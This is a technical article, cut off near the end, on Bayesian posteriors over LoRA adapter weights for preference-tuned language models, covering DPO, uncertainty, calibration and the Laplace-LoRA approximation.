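# Bayesian posteriors over LoRA parameters in preference-tuned language models

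## Background: adapters, preference training and posteriors

A Bayesian posterior over LoRA parameters is a probability distribution over the small set of weights that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, adds to a large language model. Developers who tune a model on human preferences usually finish with a single setting of those weights. A single setting does not show which of the model's judgements the training data strongly supports and which it barely constrains. A posterior retains this information by giving each setting a probability based on how plausible it is after training. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, presented what they describe as the first inference method specifically for LoRA weights, and tested it on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian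 Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, then applied the method to models trained on human preferences.

### The adapter

A language model of the usual transformer design consists largely of weight matrices that multiply vectors. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each chosen matrix W₀ and training a small correction beside it. For an input vector a, the adapted layer outputs

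h = W₀a + BAa

If W₀ is an n_out × n_in matrix, then B is n_out × r and A is r × n_in, where the rank r is far smaller than n_out or n_in. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ but is determined by many fewer parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, while W₀ has about 16.8 million. This difference in size is the main reason for placing a distribution on the adapter and keeping W₀ fixed.

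Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the frozen one. Hu and colleagues also multiply the correction by a constant α/r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. The equation above folds this constant into B. Any probability distribution over the entries of B has to account for the constant, because it changes how much a weight of a given size affects the output.

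Here θ stands for all the entries of the A and B matrices in a model. Which layers receive an adapter is a design choice. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for posteriors of this kind, attaches rank-8 adapters to the query and value projections in every attention layer and to the final output layer.

### Learning from comparisons

A preference dataset D is a collection of comparisons. Each one contains a prompt x and two responses, and an annotator has preferred one of them, y_w, to the other, y_l. Most training methods connect these choices to a numerical score through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y) and that

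P(annotator prefers y_w to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, and a reward gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone leaves it unchanged (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Therefore, no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. This limit matters when interpreting a posterior's spread for a single reward score.

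A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a fine-tuned language model, add a linear layer that outputs one number, and minimise the average over D of

L_RM = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

There are two common ways to use the result. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward, with no further training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself. It searches for a policy π, meaning a distribution over responses for each prompt, that maximises

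(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

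Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the best possible policy for the RLHF objective, which is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that expression for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible responses, far too large to compute. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

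L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The scaled log-ratio inside the brackets acts as an implicit reward. If the reference policy is the frozen model without its adapter, every implicit reward is zero when training begins, and each comparison contributes a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Training then widens the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses, and the pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly produce the largest updates.

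Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the score from a trained reward model while the true quality of the responses falls. Measuring it against human judgement is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, then scored the responses produced by optimising against those proxies. Most later experiments use the same design. In an extreme case from Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper, a policy was asked about companies that give back to the community and responded with a loop of phrases about quality and integrity. The proxy scored the answer at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

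How far a reward model can usefully be optimised depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and found that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the reference policy. Once K passes the order of log M, more divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. This limit applies to the dataset as a whole, whereas a posterior is an attempt to indicate which particular scores the comparisons support.

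### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference combines two ingredients. The prior p(θ) states which adapter weights are plausible before training. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a given adapter assigns to the choices that the annotators made. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to one over all θ, is the posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

The usual prior for each adapter weight is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. Zero is a sensible centre because a zero adapter leaves the frozen model unchanged. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, note that the fine-tuning data have little effect if the prior variance is very small, and that the pretrained weights no longer constrain the result if it is very large. They place their prior on the full weight matrix,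 centred on its pretrained value, which penalises the size of the product BA. Yang and colleagues' prior penalises the entries of A and B separately, so the two priors can rank the same pair of adapters differently.

For preference training the likelihood is already at hand. The reward-model loss is the negative logarithm of a Bradley-Terry probability, and so is the DPO loss, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise presents as a negative log-likelihood. Taking logarithms of the posterior therefore gives

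−log p(θ | D) = (sum of the losses over D) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + constant

The adapter that minimises this expression is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) adapter, the most probable single setting, and ordinary training with weight decay is a search for it. Building the whole posterior requires the summed loss, whereas training code normally minimises the average. Using the average without multiplying it by the number of comparisons gives the posterior for a dataset with one example. The sum also treats the annotators' choices as independent given θ, so a dataset full of near-duplicate pairs will produce a narrower posterior than the evidence warrants.

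With a posterior in hand there are two ways to predict the outcome c of a new comparison q. One is to plug in the MAP adapter and read off its probability. The other, the posterior predictive, averages the predictions of all adapters according to their posterior probability:

p(c | q, D) = ∫ p(c | q, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(c | q, θₛ)

The right-hand side approximates the integral, which has no closed form, with an average over S adapters drawn from the posterior. Samplawski and colleagues use ten. Averaging predictions can give quite a different result from using a single intermediate adapter. Suppose two equally probable adapters put the reward gap between two responses at 0 and 4. An adapter halfway between them, with a gap of 2, predicts a preference with probability 0.88. Averaging the two adapters' predictions, 0.5 and 0.98, gives 0.74. The average is less confident because one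 of the adapters gives both responses the same reward.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A predicted preference of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Annotators may split evenly over two equally good answers, in which case more data will only confirm the split. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the outcome varies even when the parameters are known. Or the training set may contain nothing like this pair, so that plausible adapters give conflicting predictions. This uncertainty is epistemic, and further comparisons could reduce it. Balabanov and Linander illustrate the difference with unfinished sentences. "The color of the sky is" has several good continuations however much text a model has trained on. "Large language models are" is easy to complete, but a model trained before the term existed has no basis for completing it.

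Mutual information separates the two. For a binary choice with probability p, the entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It peaks at log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), when p = 0.5. The mutual information between the outcome and the adapter weights is then

I = h(average of the predictions) − average of h(each prediction)

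If two equally probable adapters assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same preference, their average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the mutual information between the preference label and the adapter is about 0.37 nats. If both adapters instead assign 0.5, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each prediction alone also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The posterior predictive is the same in both cases, but another label would be worth collecting only in the first.

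Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this quantity to decide which examples to label next. It is the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over parameters from a new label. Computing that entropy directly over millions of adapter weights would be infeasible, but the rearranged form above requires only the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome under each sampled adapter. Houlsby and colleagues showed that this form also applies to pairwise preferences, because predicting a preference is a classification problem whose input is a pair.

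Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A language model asked for the square root of 123456789 may spread its probability over many answers, although only one is right. Balabanov and Linander count this as aleatoric because the architecture may be unable to do better with any amount of training. Mutual information also measures only disagreement among the sampled adapters. If they all overrate long answers to the same degree, they do not disagree, and mutual information does not detect the error.

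### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting test predictions into bins by confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, so confident errors raise it sharply.

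Higher accuracy does not guarantee better NLL or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration can worsen even as classification error falls, and adapters trained on little data show the same pattern. On a two-option commonsense task with 640 training examples, Samplawski and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA training raised accuracy from 0.511 to 0.760 but also raised NLL from 1.656 to 2.614. Assigning each option a probability of 0.5 every time would have given an NLL of 0.69. On comparisons where each option wins half the time, that constant prediction has an ECE of zero even though it is useless for choosing between responses, so ECE needs to be read together with NLL or accuracy.

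## Why place the uncertainty on the adapter weights

Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods suit fine-tuning better than pretraining. Pretraining datasets are enormous, and large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, so earlier Bayesian language models, most of which dealt with pretraining, took a lot of compute to scale and had no clear advantage. Fine-tuning uses far less data, tends to produce overconfident models, and takes little enough compute to leave room for more. They place the posterior on the adapter because it contains everything that fine-tuning changed, it is small, a zero-centred prior ties it to the frozen model, and copies of it are easy to store and exchange.

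### How scarce preference data are

The claim about overconfidence has reasonable support. Yang and colleagues measured ECE after 5,000 training steps on Winogrande, a commonsense task, and found 31.2 per cent with the small training set and 23.0 per cent with the medium one. But on BoolQ, a set of true/false reading questions, ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of only 4.0 per cent, so a posterior has little to correct there.

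*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a DPO run on 8,000 pairs, while Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons. Both datasets provide little information per adapter weight. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit of information about θ. For N comparisons, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is therefore at most N bits when averaged over datasets drawn from the prior predictive distribution. For an adapter with 4.5 million weights, this is at most 0.002 bits per weight from 8,000 comparisons and at most 0.07 from 300,000.

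To a first approximation, a comparison constrains the adapter weights θ only along the gradient of its reward gap. So 8,000 comparisons constrain at most 8,000 of the 4.5 million directions in parameter space, and the posterior keeps the prior variance 1/λ in all the others. If the gradient for a new pair has a component g⊥ outside the span of the training pairs' gradients, that component adds ‖g⊥‖²/λ to the variance of the predicted gap. The prediction for an unfamiliar pair can therefore have a wide spread, and its width depends heavily on λ.

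### What the comparisons determine

The comparisons constrain θ only through the product BA. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, the factors VA and BV⁻¹ give the same update for every invertible matrix V. At rank 8, V has 64 free entries, so the 65,536 adapter entries for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix describe updates with only 65,472 degrees of freedom. The difference is small, but it means that the variance of a single entry of A is not very informative, because an equally good adapter can have quite different entries. The uncertainty in BA is more useful, and the uncertainty in the predictions is better still.

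The Gaussian prior removes part of this ambiguity by favouring, among all pairs of factors with the same product, those with the smallest ‖A‖² + ‖B‖². At that minimum, the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) equals λ times the sum of the singular values of BA, so MAP training under this prior favours updates concentrated in a few directions. The prior does not remove rotational ambiguity, since an orthogonal V changes neither norm. Each rank-8 adapter therefore has a 28-dimensional family of equally probable MAP settings, and a Gaussian centred on one of them covers only nearby settings. Omitting the rotated copies does no harm in itself, because they all make identical predictions.

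### Parameter and memory counts

Llama-2-7B, the model in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, has 32 layers, each with a query matrix and a value matrix of size 4,096 × 4,096. Rank-8 adapters on these 64 matrices have 64 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 4,194,304 parameters. The output layer maps 4,096 numbers to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its adapter adds 8 × (4,096 + 32,000) = 288,768. The total is about 4.5 million. Yang and colleagues report roughly 6 million, but the difference does not change the conclusion.

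A Gaussian posterior needs a mean and a covariance matrix, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the adapter's 4.5 million parameters, that is 2 × 10¹³ entries, or about 80 terabytes at four bytes each. The covariance for all 7 billion weights would take about 200 exabytes. Restricting the posterior to the adapter therefore shrinks the covariance by a factor of more than two million, but it is still far too large to store. Keeping one dense block for each A and each B matrix, and ignoring correlations between matrices, reduces this to about 0.8 terabytes. Treating every weight as independent takes only 18 megabytes, but Yang and colleagues found that this diagonal version did not consistently improve calibration.

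An adapter posterior is therefore tractable only with further structure, most often Kronecker-factored curvature, which approximates each layer's block of the curvature matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The measured overhead is then low. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, memory use rose from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes on the small Winogrande set, and total running time rose by 2 to 14 per cent across six tasks. Those running times include computing the curvature ten times per run, although a user would need to compute it only once.

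The adapter also compares well with less obvious places to put a distribution, such as the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other. Some earlier Bayesian work on fine-tuning used these weights, but a model computes them afresh for each input, so their number grows with the dataset. Yang and colleagues estimate about one billion of them for 1,000 sequences of 30 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model.

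The adapter's clearest practical advantage is storage. At two bytes per weight, a 4.5-million-parameter adapter occupies 9 megabytes and the frozen model about 14 gigabytes, so ten posterior samples add less than 1 per cent. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can hold many adapters in memory and process requests for different adapters in the same batch. This saves memory, but averaging over ten samples still takes roughly as much computation as ten passes through the model, because once two adapters produce different outputs at one layer, every later layer has to process both versions.

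### The frozen model as the prior mean

If A and B are independent and have zero mean, the expected value of BA is zero and the prior mean of the adapted matrix is W₀. But the prior can still put most of its probability on useless models. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products and has prior variance r/λ². With r = 8 and λ = 1, the standard deviation is 2.8. A layer that roughly preserves the scale of a 4,096-entry input has weights of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the entries of a typical BA drawn from this prior would be far larger than the pretrained weights. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.016 requires a λ of about 180.

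Common practice weakens the link further. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned with weight decay set to zero, so the prior did not affect the trained adapter, only the spread they calculated around it. The centre of their posterior is a setting reached by maximising the likelihood for a limited number of steps, which is not strictly a MAP estimate. Starting from B = 0 and stopping early partly replace the prior's effect on training.

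Some evidence suggests that the low-rank form also helps. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which LoRA shifted a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did during instruction tuning. It also describes LoRA as more sensitive to the learning rate. The centre of the posterior therefore depends on the learning rate, which appears in neither the prior nor the likelihood, and changing it may move the centre by more than the posterior's width.

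### What the restriction leaves out

An adapter posterior treats the frozen weights W₀, the rank and the choice of layers as known. Pretraining with a different random seed would have produced a different W₀, and adapters trained on that model might rank some responses differently. The posterior does not include this variation.

Errors from pretraining are a more serious omission. Suppose the frozen model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, and the preference data consist mostly of comparisons about tone and clarity. Those comparisons don't train the adapter to correct the dose. The sampled adapters may then all give the dangerous answer a high reward, and their agreement will look like confidence. LoRA ensembles on one frozen model can share errors in the same way.

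The adapter also limits which weight changes are possible under the posterior. Small changes δA and δB around the trained adapter alter the weight matrix by δB·A + B·δA. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, these alterations span 65,472 of 16.8 million dimensions, or 0.4 per cent. A matrix without an adapter has no variance. Under the query, value and output placement, this includes every matrix in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which hold most of each transformer layer's parameters.

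### When low rank is enough for preference tuning

If low-rank training produced worse models than full fine-tuning, a posterior over the adapter weights would describe uncertainty around a poor solution. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate for each condition. On supervised instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters followed almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, with higher ranks falling behind later. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

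Thinking Machines explains the difference by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the adapter's capacity. In its policy-gradient method, each sampled answer supplies roughly one bit because the only feedback is a single reward. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Preference labels also carry at most one bit each, so the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments contains about as much information as that training run. By this reasoning, a rank-8 adapter has ample capacity for preference data. The inference is indirect because Thinking Machines tested neither reward models nor DPO. Sufficient capacity also does not guarantee that training will find a good solution. The company's article reports that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more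 than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank does not help.

Placement mattered more than rank in these experiments. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP blocks alone, even with nearly equal parameter counts (0.25 billion for attention at rank 256 and 0.24 billion for MLP at rank 128). This is awkward for adapter posteriors, because Yang and colleagues and Samplawski and colleagues both leave the MLP blocks without adapters. Covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 would take about 22 million parameters, and a dense covariance over them would take about 2 petabytes. Adding adapters to the MLP blocks therefore makes the posterior harder to compute and more dependent on structural approximations.

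More direct evidence on preference training is limited but mostly favourable. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), another review, cites a study of RLHF on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter with 1.3 per cent of the trainable parameters reached 97.8 per cent of the full fine-tuning score on a mathematics competition.

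These results do not show that unrestricted preference training makes low-rank changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after full-parameter training. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, 81.4 per cent of the weights did not change beyond a small numerical tolerance, yet the update matrices had on average 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank. These sparse, nearly full-rank updates are quite unlike the low-rank updates that LoRA imposes.

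Rank, however, counts every nonzero singular value, including those too small to affect behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) kept only the largest singular component of each full-parameter update and rescaled it to the strength of the original. On average, this recovered 99.17 per cent of the reasoning performance of models trained by reinforcement learning. It did not work for supervised fine-tuning or distillation. An update can therefore have nearly full rank while a single direction accounts for most of its measured benefit, though the paper studied reasoning tasks, not human preferences.

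Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, give the strongest reason for caution. They split trained adapters into a "head" of the 16 largest singular components and a "tail" of the rest, then loaded each part into the base model separately. The head reproduced most of the change in behaviour, while the tail alone produced little. But when they restricted training to the head, the model failed to recover the full solution, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Low rank may therefore look sufficient on familiar prompts but fall short on unfamiliar ones, where a developer most wants a reliable estimate of uncertainty. Their controlled tests used tasks with checkable answers, so it is unclear how far this extends to ordinary human comparisons.

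All of these experiments compare scores or losses. Equal scores do not imply equal uncertainty, since two families of models can share a best member but differ in how widely the plausible alternatives spread. The best theoretical argument that LoRA and full fine-tuning should have similar uncertainty treats the reward as a linear function of the parameters near the trained solution. Under a Gaussian prior, the prior covariance between two rewards is then the inner product of their gradients divided by λ. Thinking Machines cites a theoretical result that these inner products are approximately the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning if the adapters cover the layers with most of the parameters. If that holds, a posterior over adapters and a posterior over all the weights should give similar predictive uncertainty once λ is adjusted. However, the result describes a small amount of fine-tuning,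 and adapters on only the query and value matrices do not meet its condition.

### Other subsets of the parameters

The adapter is one of several small sets of parameters over which the posterior could be defined. The counts below assume a model the size of Llama-2-7B and four bytes per covariance entry.

| Parameters with a distribution | Number | Dense covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7 billion | 200 exabytes |
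| Rank-8 adapters on queries, values and output | 4.5 million | 80 terabytes |
| Rank-8 adapter on the output layer only | 288,768 | 330 gigabytes |
| 8 × 8 projected cores on queries, values and output | 4,160 | 69 megabytes |
| Final linear layer of a reward model | 4,096 | 67 megabytes |

A last-layer posterior is the simplest alternative. For a reward model, it needs no structural approximation, and sampling takes almost no compute because every sample reuses the last-layer inputs from a single pass through the network. However, it doesn't account for uncertainty about those inputs.

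Yang and colleagues compared a posterior over only the output-layer adapter with one over all the adapters. When they set λ from the training data alone, the full posterior did much better. On the small Winogrande set, NLL was 3.15 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.98 with the output-layer posterior and 0.60 with the full one. On the medium set, the figures were 1.51, 1.45 and 0.63. When they instead used a validation set to choose both λ and the training checkpoint, the two posteriors performed almost equally, with NLLs of 0.68 and 0.66 on the small set and 0.56 and 0.55 on the medium one. So a developer with held-out comparisons may gain little on familiar data from including the earlier layers. With λ again set from the training data, the full posterior also did much better under a change of task. A model trained on one set of science questions and tested on a harder set had an NLL of 0.90 with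 all adapters and 1.30 with the output layer alone.

Subnetwork inference, which Daxberger and colleagues proposed in 2021, places the uncertainty on a few of the original weights, selected from anywhere in the network. It ranks the weights by an estimate of their posterior variance that takes little compute, fits a full covariance to the highest-ranked ones and fixes the others at their trained values. This avoids the redundancy between A and B but requires a selection step over the whole model. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest another selection rule, using the weights that DPO changes. In their 8-billion-parameter model, that would still mean about 1.5 billion weights, over 300 times as many as in the adapter.

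Izmailov and colleagues' subspace inference (2019) instead restricts the network to w = w̄ + Pz, where w̄ is a trained solution, P contains a few fixed directions, and only the short vector z is random. The directions can come from the path the weights followed during training. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, apply a related idea to adapters. They insert a small r × r matrix R between the two factors, giving an update BRA, and freeze A and B. By default, A and B come from the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix. Only R has a posterior, so each matrix contributes r² parameters instead of r(n_in + n_out). If A and B have full rank, each update corresponds to exactly one R. Dubovik and colleagues report that covariances of rank 2 were often sufficient in this smaller space.

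Saving parameters this way depends on choosing good directions before seeing what fine-tuning requires. Dubovik and colleagues' default assumes that the new task resembles the pretraining task. If a preference depends on a direction that the frozen factors exclude, the model can neither learn that preference nor represent uncertainty about it. A standard adapter learns its directions from the preference comparisons, which is the main benefit of its extra parameters.

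In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue against seeing all of these restrictions as compromises forced by the computation that a posterior over every weight requires. They prove that a sufficiently wide network with only n random biases can approximate any continuous conditional distribution over n-dimensional outputs, provided the randomness enters before the last layer. They first show that sampling from such a distribution amounts to applying a fixed function to the input and independent noise. A network that carries both the input and the noise forward can then learn that function.

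The theorem is of limited help for adapter posteriors because it concerns which output distributions a network can represent, and a deterministic network can already represent any probability for a two-way preference. The theorem does not address whether the posterior's spread over a subset of weights reflects a shortage of data.

Sharma and colleagues tested the choice of subset more directly. On an image-classification task, a Laplace approximation over the first and last layers slightly outperformed one over the whole network, with 900 times fewer random parameters. It also outperformed one over a subnetwork chosen by Daxberger and colleagues' method. With a simple variational posterior, making every weight random raised negative log-likelihood from 0.187 to 0.214, whereas making only the output layer and the last block random lowered it to 0.168. The best subset changed with the inference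 method, and the experiments used small regression models and image classifiers, so they do not show that LoRA weights are the right choice for a language model.

Sharma and colleagues give reason to doubt that a posterior over all the weights would be a better standard, even if it could be computed. They re-examined samples from an earlier project that had used 512 specialised processors to sample the full posterior of an image classifier. Three independent runs gave the same prediction on 90 per cent of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60 per cent of images with some kinds of corruption, so even that much computation had not represented the full posterior faithfully. They conclude that a network that treats only some of its weights as random is a model in its own right and should be judged by its predictions. It is therefore more useful to test an adapter posterior on held-out data,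 including some unlike the training data, than to ask how close it is to a full posterior that nobody can compute.

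## Fitting a Gaussian posterior around a trained adapter

Yang and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in 2023. The method starts with an adapter trained in the ordinary way and estimates how far its weights could move before the training data became much less probable. This gives a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, narrow in directions where small changes hurt the fit and wide where they make no difference. Because these steps come after training, a developer can apply the method to an existing adapter as long as the training data are still available.

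### From trained weights to a covariance

The Laplace approximation replaces the logarithm of the posterior with a quadratic around its maximum, θ_MAP. The slope is zero at a maximum, so the curvature determines the shape of the quadratic, and a quadratic log-probability is a Gaussian:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Here F is the curvature from the data and λI is the curvature from the prior. The posterior has low variance in directions where the curvature is high.

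The obvious choice for F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood. But a neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which could imply negative variances. Yang and colleagues instead use the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues:

F = Σₙ E[ ∇ log p(c | qₙ, θ) · ∇ log p(c | qₙ, θ)ᵀ ], at θ = θ_MAP

The expectation runs over outcomes c drawn from the model's own predictions for example qₙ. The true labels therefore affect F only through the weights that training reached. For a two-way choice with predicted probability pₙ = σ(dₙ), where dₙ is the gap between the two scores, the expectation simplifies to

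F = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) · ∇dₙ ∇dₙᵀ

A comparison the model predicts at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 in this sum, while one it predicts at 0.999 has a weight of 0.001.

The equations in the original paper mistakenly differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm and give the prior term the wrong sign. The pseudocode also labels F + λI the covariance, when it is the inverse covariance. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) gives the form used here.

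### An example with one weight

Suppose a reward model has a single weight w, which multiplies a single feature of each response. In 20 comparisons, the first response exceeds the second by 1 on this feature, and annotators prefer it 15 times. The reward gap is then w in every comparison. With λ = 1, the log posterior is, up to a constant,

15 log σ(w) + 5 log σ(−w) − w²/2

Setting its slope to zero gives 15 − 20σ(w) = w, so the MAP weight is about 0.88. Without the prior it would be 1.10, which reproduces the observed 75 per cent. The predicted preference at the MAP weight is 0.706, so F = 20 × 0.706 × 0.294 = 4.15. The variance is 1/(4.15 + 1) = 0.194 and the standard deviation is 0.44.

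Now take a new pair whose feature difference is 5, well outside the training data. The MAP weight predicts a gap of 4.4 and a preference of 98.8 per cent. But the gap has a standard deviation of 5 × 0.44 = 2.2, so a gap near zero is only two standard deviations away. A common closed-form approximation to the average preference, for a gap with mean m and variance v, is

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

This gives about 93 per cent. Averaging over the Gaussian numerically gives 93.9 per cent, and averaging over the true posterior gives 94.5 per cent. The Gaussian prediction is therefore slightly too low here, but the error is small compared with the correction from averaging, which raises the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the other response from 1.2 per cent to about 6 per cent. For a pair with a feature difference of 1, like those in the training data, averaging lowers the prediction only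 from 71 to 70 per cent.

### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

F has as many entries as the covariance, so Yang and colleagues use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which ignores correlations between layers and compresses the block for each layer. If a linear layer turns an input a into Wa, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to W is gaᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The Fisher block is then a sum of terms of the form (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ). The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. KFAC replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

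F_layer ≈ N · E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ]

This substitution can place certainty in the wrong directions. Suppose a layer sees two examples, one pairing input a₁ with gradient g₁ and the other pairing a₂ with g₂. All four vectors have unit length, the two inputs are orthogonal, and so are the two gradients. The true block has a curvature of 1 in the directions for these two pairings and 0 in those for a₁ with g₂ and a₂ with g₁. KFAC assigns 0.5 to all four, so it understates the certainty about the pairings that occurred and implies some certainty about pairings that never did.

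Laplace-LoRA treats A and B as two separate linear layers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and rank 8, A has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, and B has 8 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each layer therefore has one 8 × 8 factor and one 4,096 × 4,096 factor, which is as large as the frozen weight matrix. The factors for the query, value and output adapters would take about 13 gigabytes if stored in full at four bytes per entry.

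Yang and colleagues avoid holding each large factor in memory by approximating it as UUᵀ, where U has only ten columns. The algorithm builds U one example at a time, appending the new input or gradient vector as an eleventh column, computing a singular value decomposition and keeping the ten directions with the largest singular values. All the U matrices together take about 22 megabytes.

The same structure makes the covariance easy to use. If the small factor is LLᵀ, and these factors include the multiplier N, then

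Σ = (1/λ)I − (1/λ²)(L ⊗ U) M⁻¹ (L ⊗ U)ᵀ, with M = I + (1/λ)(LᵀL ⊗ UᵀU)

At rank 8, M is only 80 × 80. The formula starts with the prior variance 1/λ in every direction and subtracts the reduction due to the data. Each adapter matrix has 32,768 weights, but the data reduce the variance in at most 80 directions. As Jiang and Park note for their own version, the truncation overstates uncertainty because the directions it drops keep their prior variance.

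Ignoring correlations between layers also tends to overstate the uncertainty of predictions. Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two weights in different layers, and N examples each contribute a curvature of 1. The data determine the sum well but not the individual weights, so the two weights are negatively correlated in the true posterior. For large N, the variance of the sum is about 1/N, but treating the weights as independent gives 2/N. The discrepancy can be much larger in a model with 130 adapter matrices. Increasing λ offsets it, but also reduces the uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, where it is most useful.

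Dropping the correlations within layers as well makes calibration worse. When Yang and colleagues used a diagonal F and set λ from the training data, ECE on BoolQ was 17.0 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for the ordinary adapter.

### Setting the prior precision

Laplace-LoRA can choose λ without held-out data by maximising the marginal likelihood, also called the model evidence. This is the probability of the training labels after averaging over all adapters that the prior allows. Under the Laplace approximation its logarithm is

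log p(D | θ_MAP) − (λ/2)‖θ_MAP‖² − ½ log det(I + F/λ)

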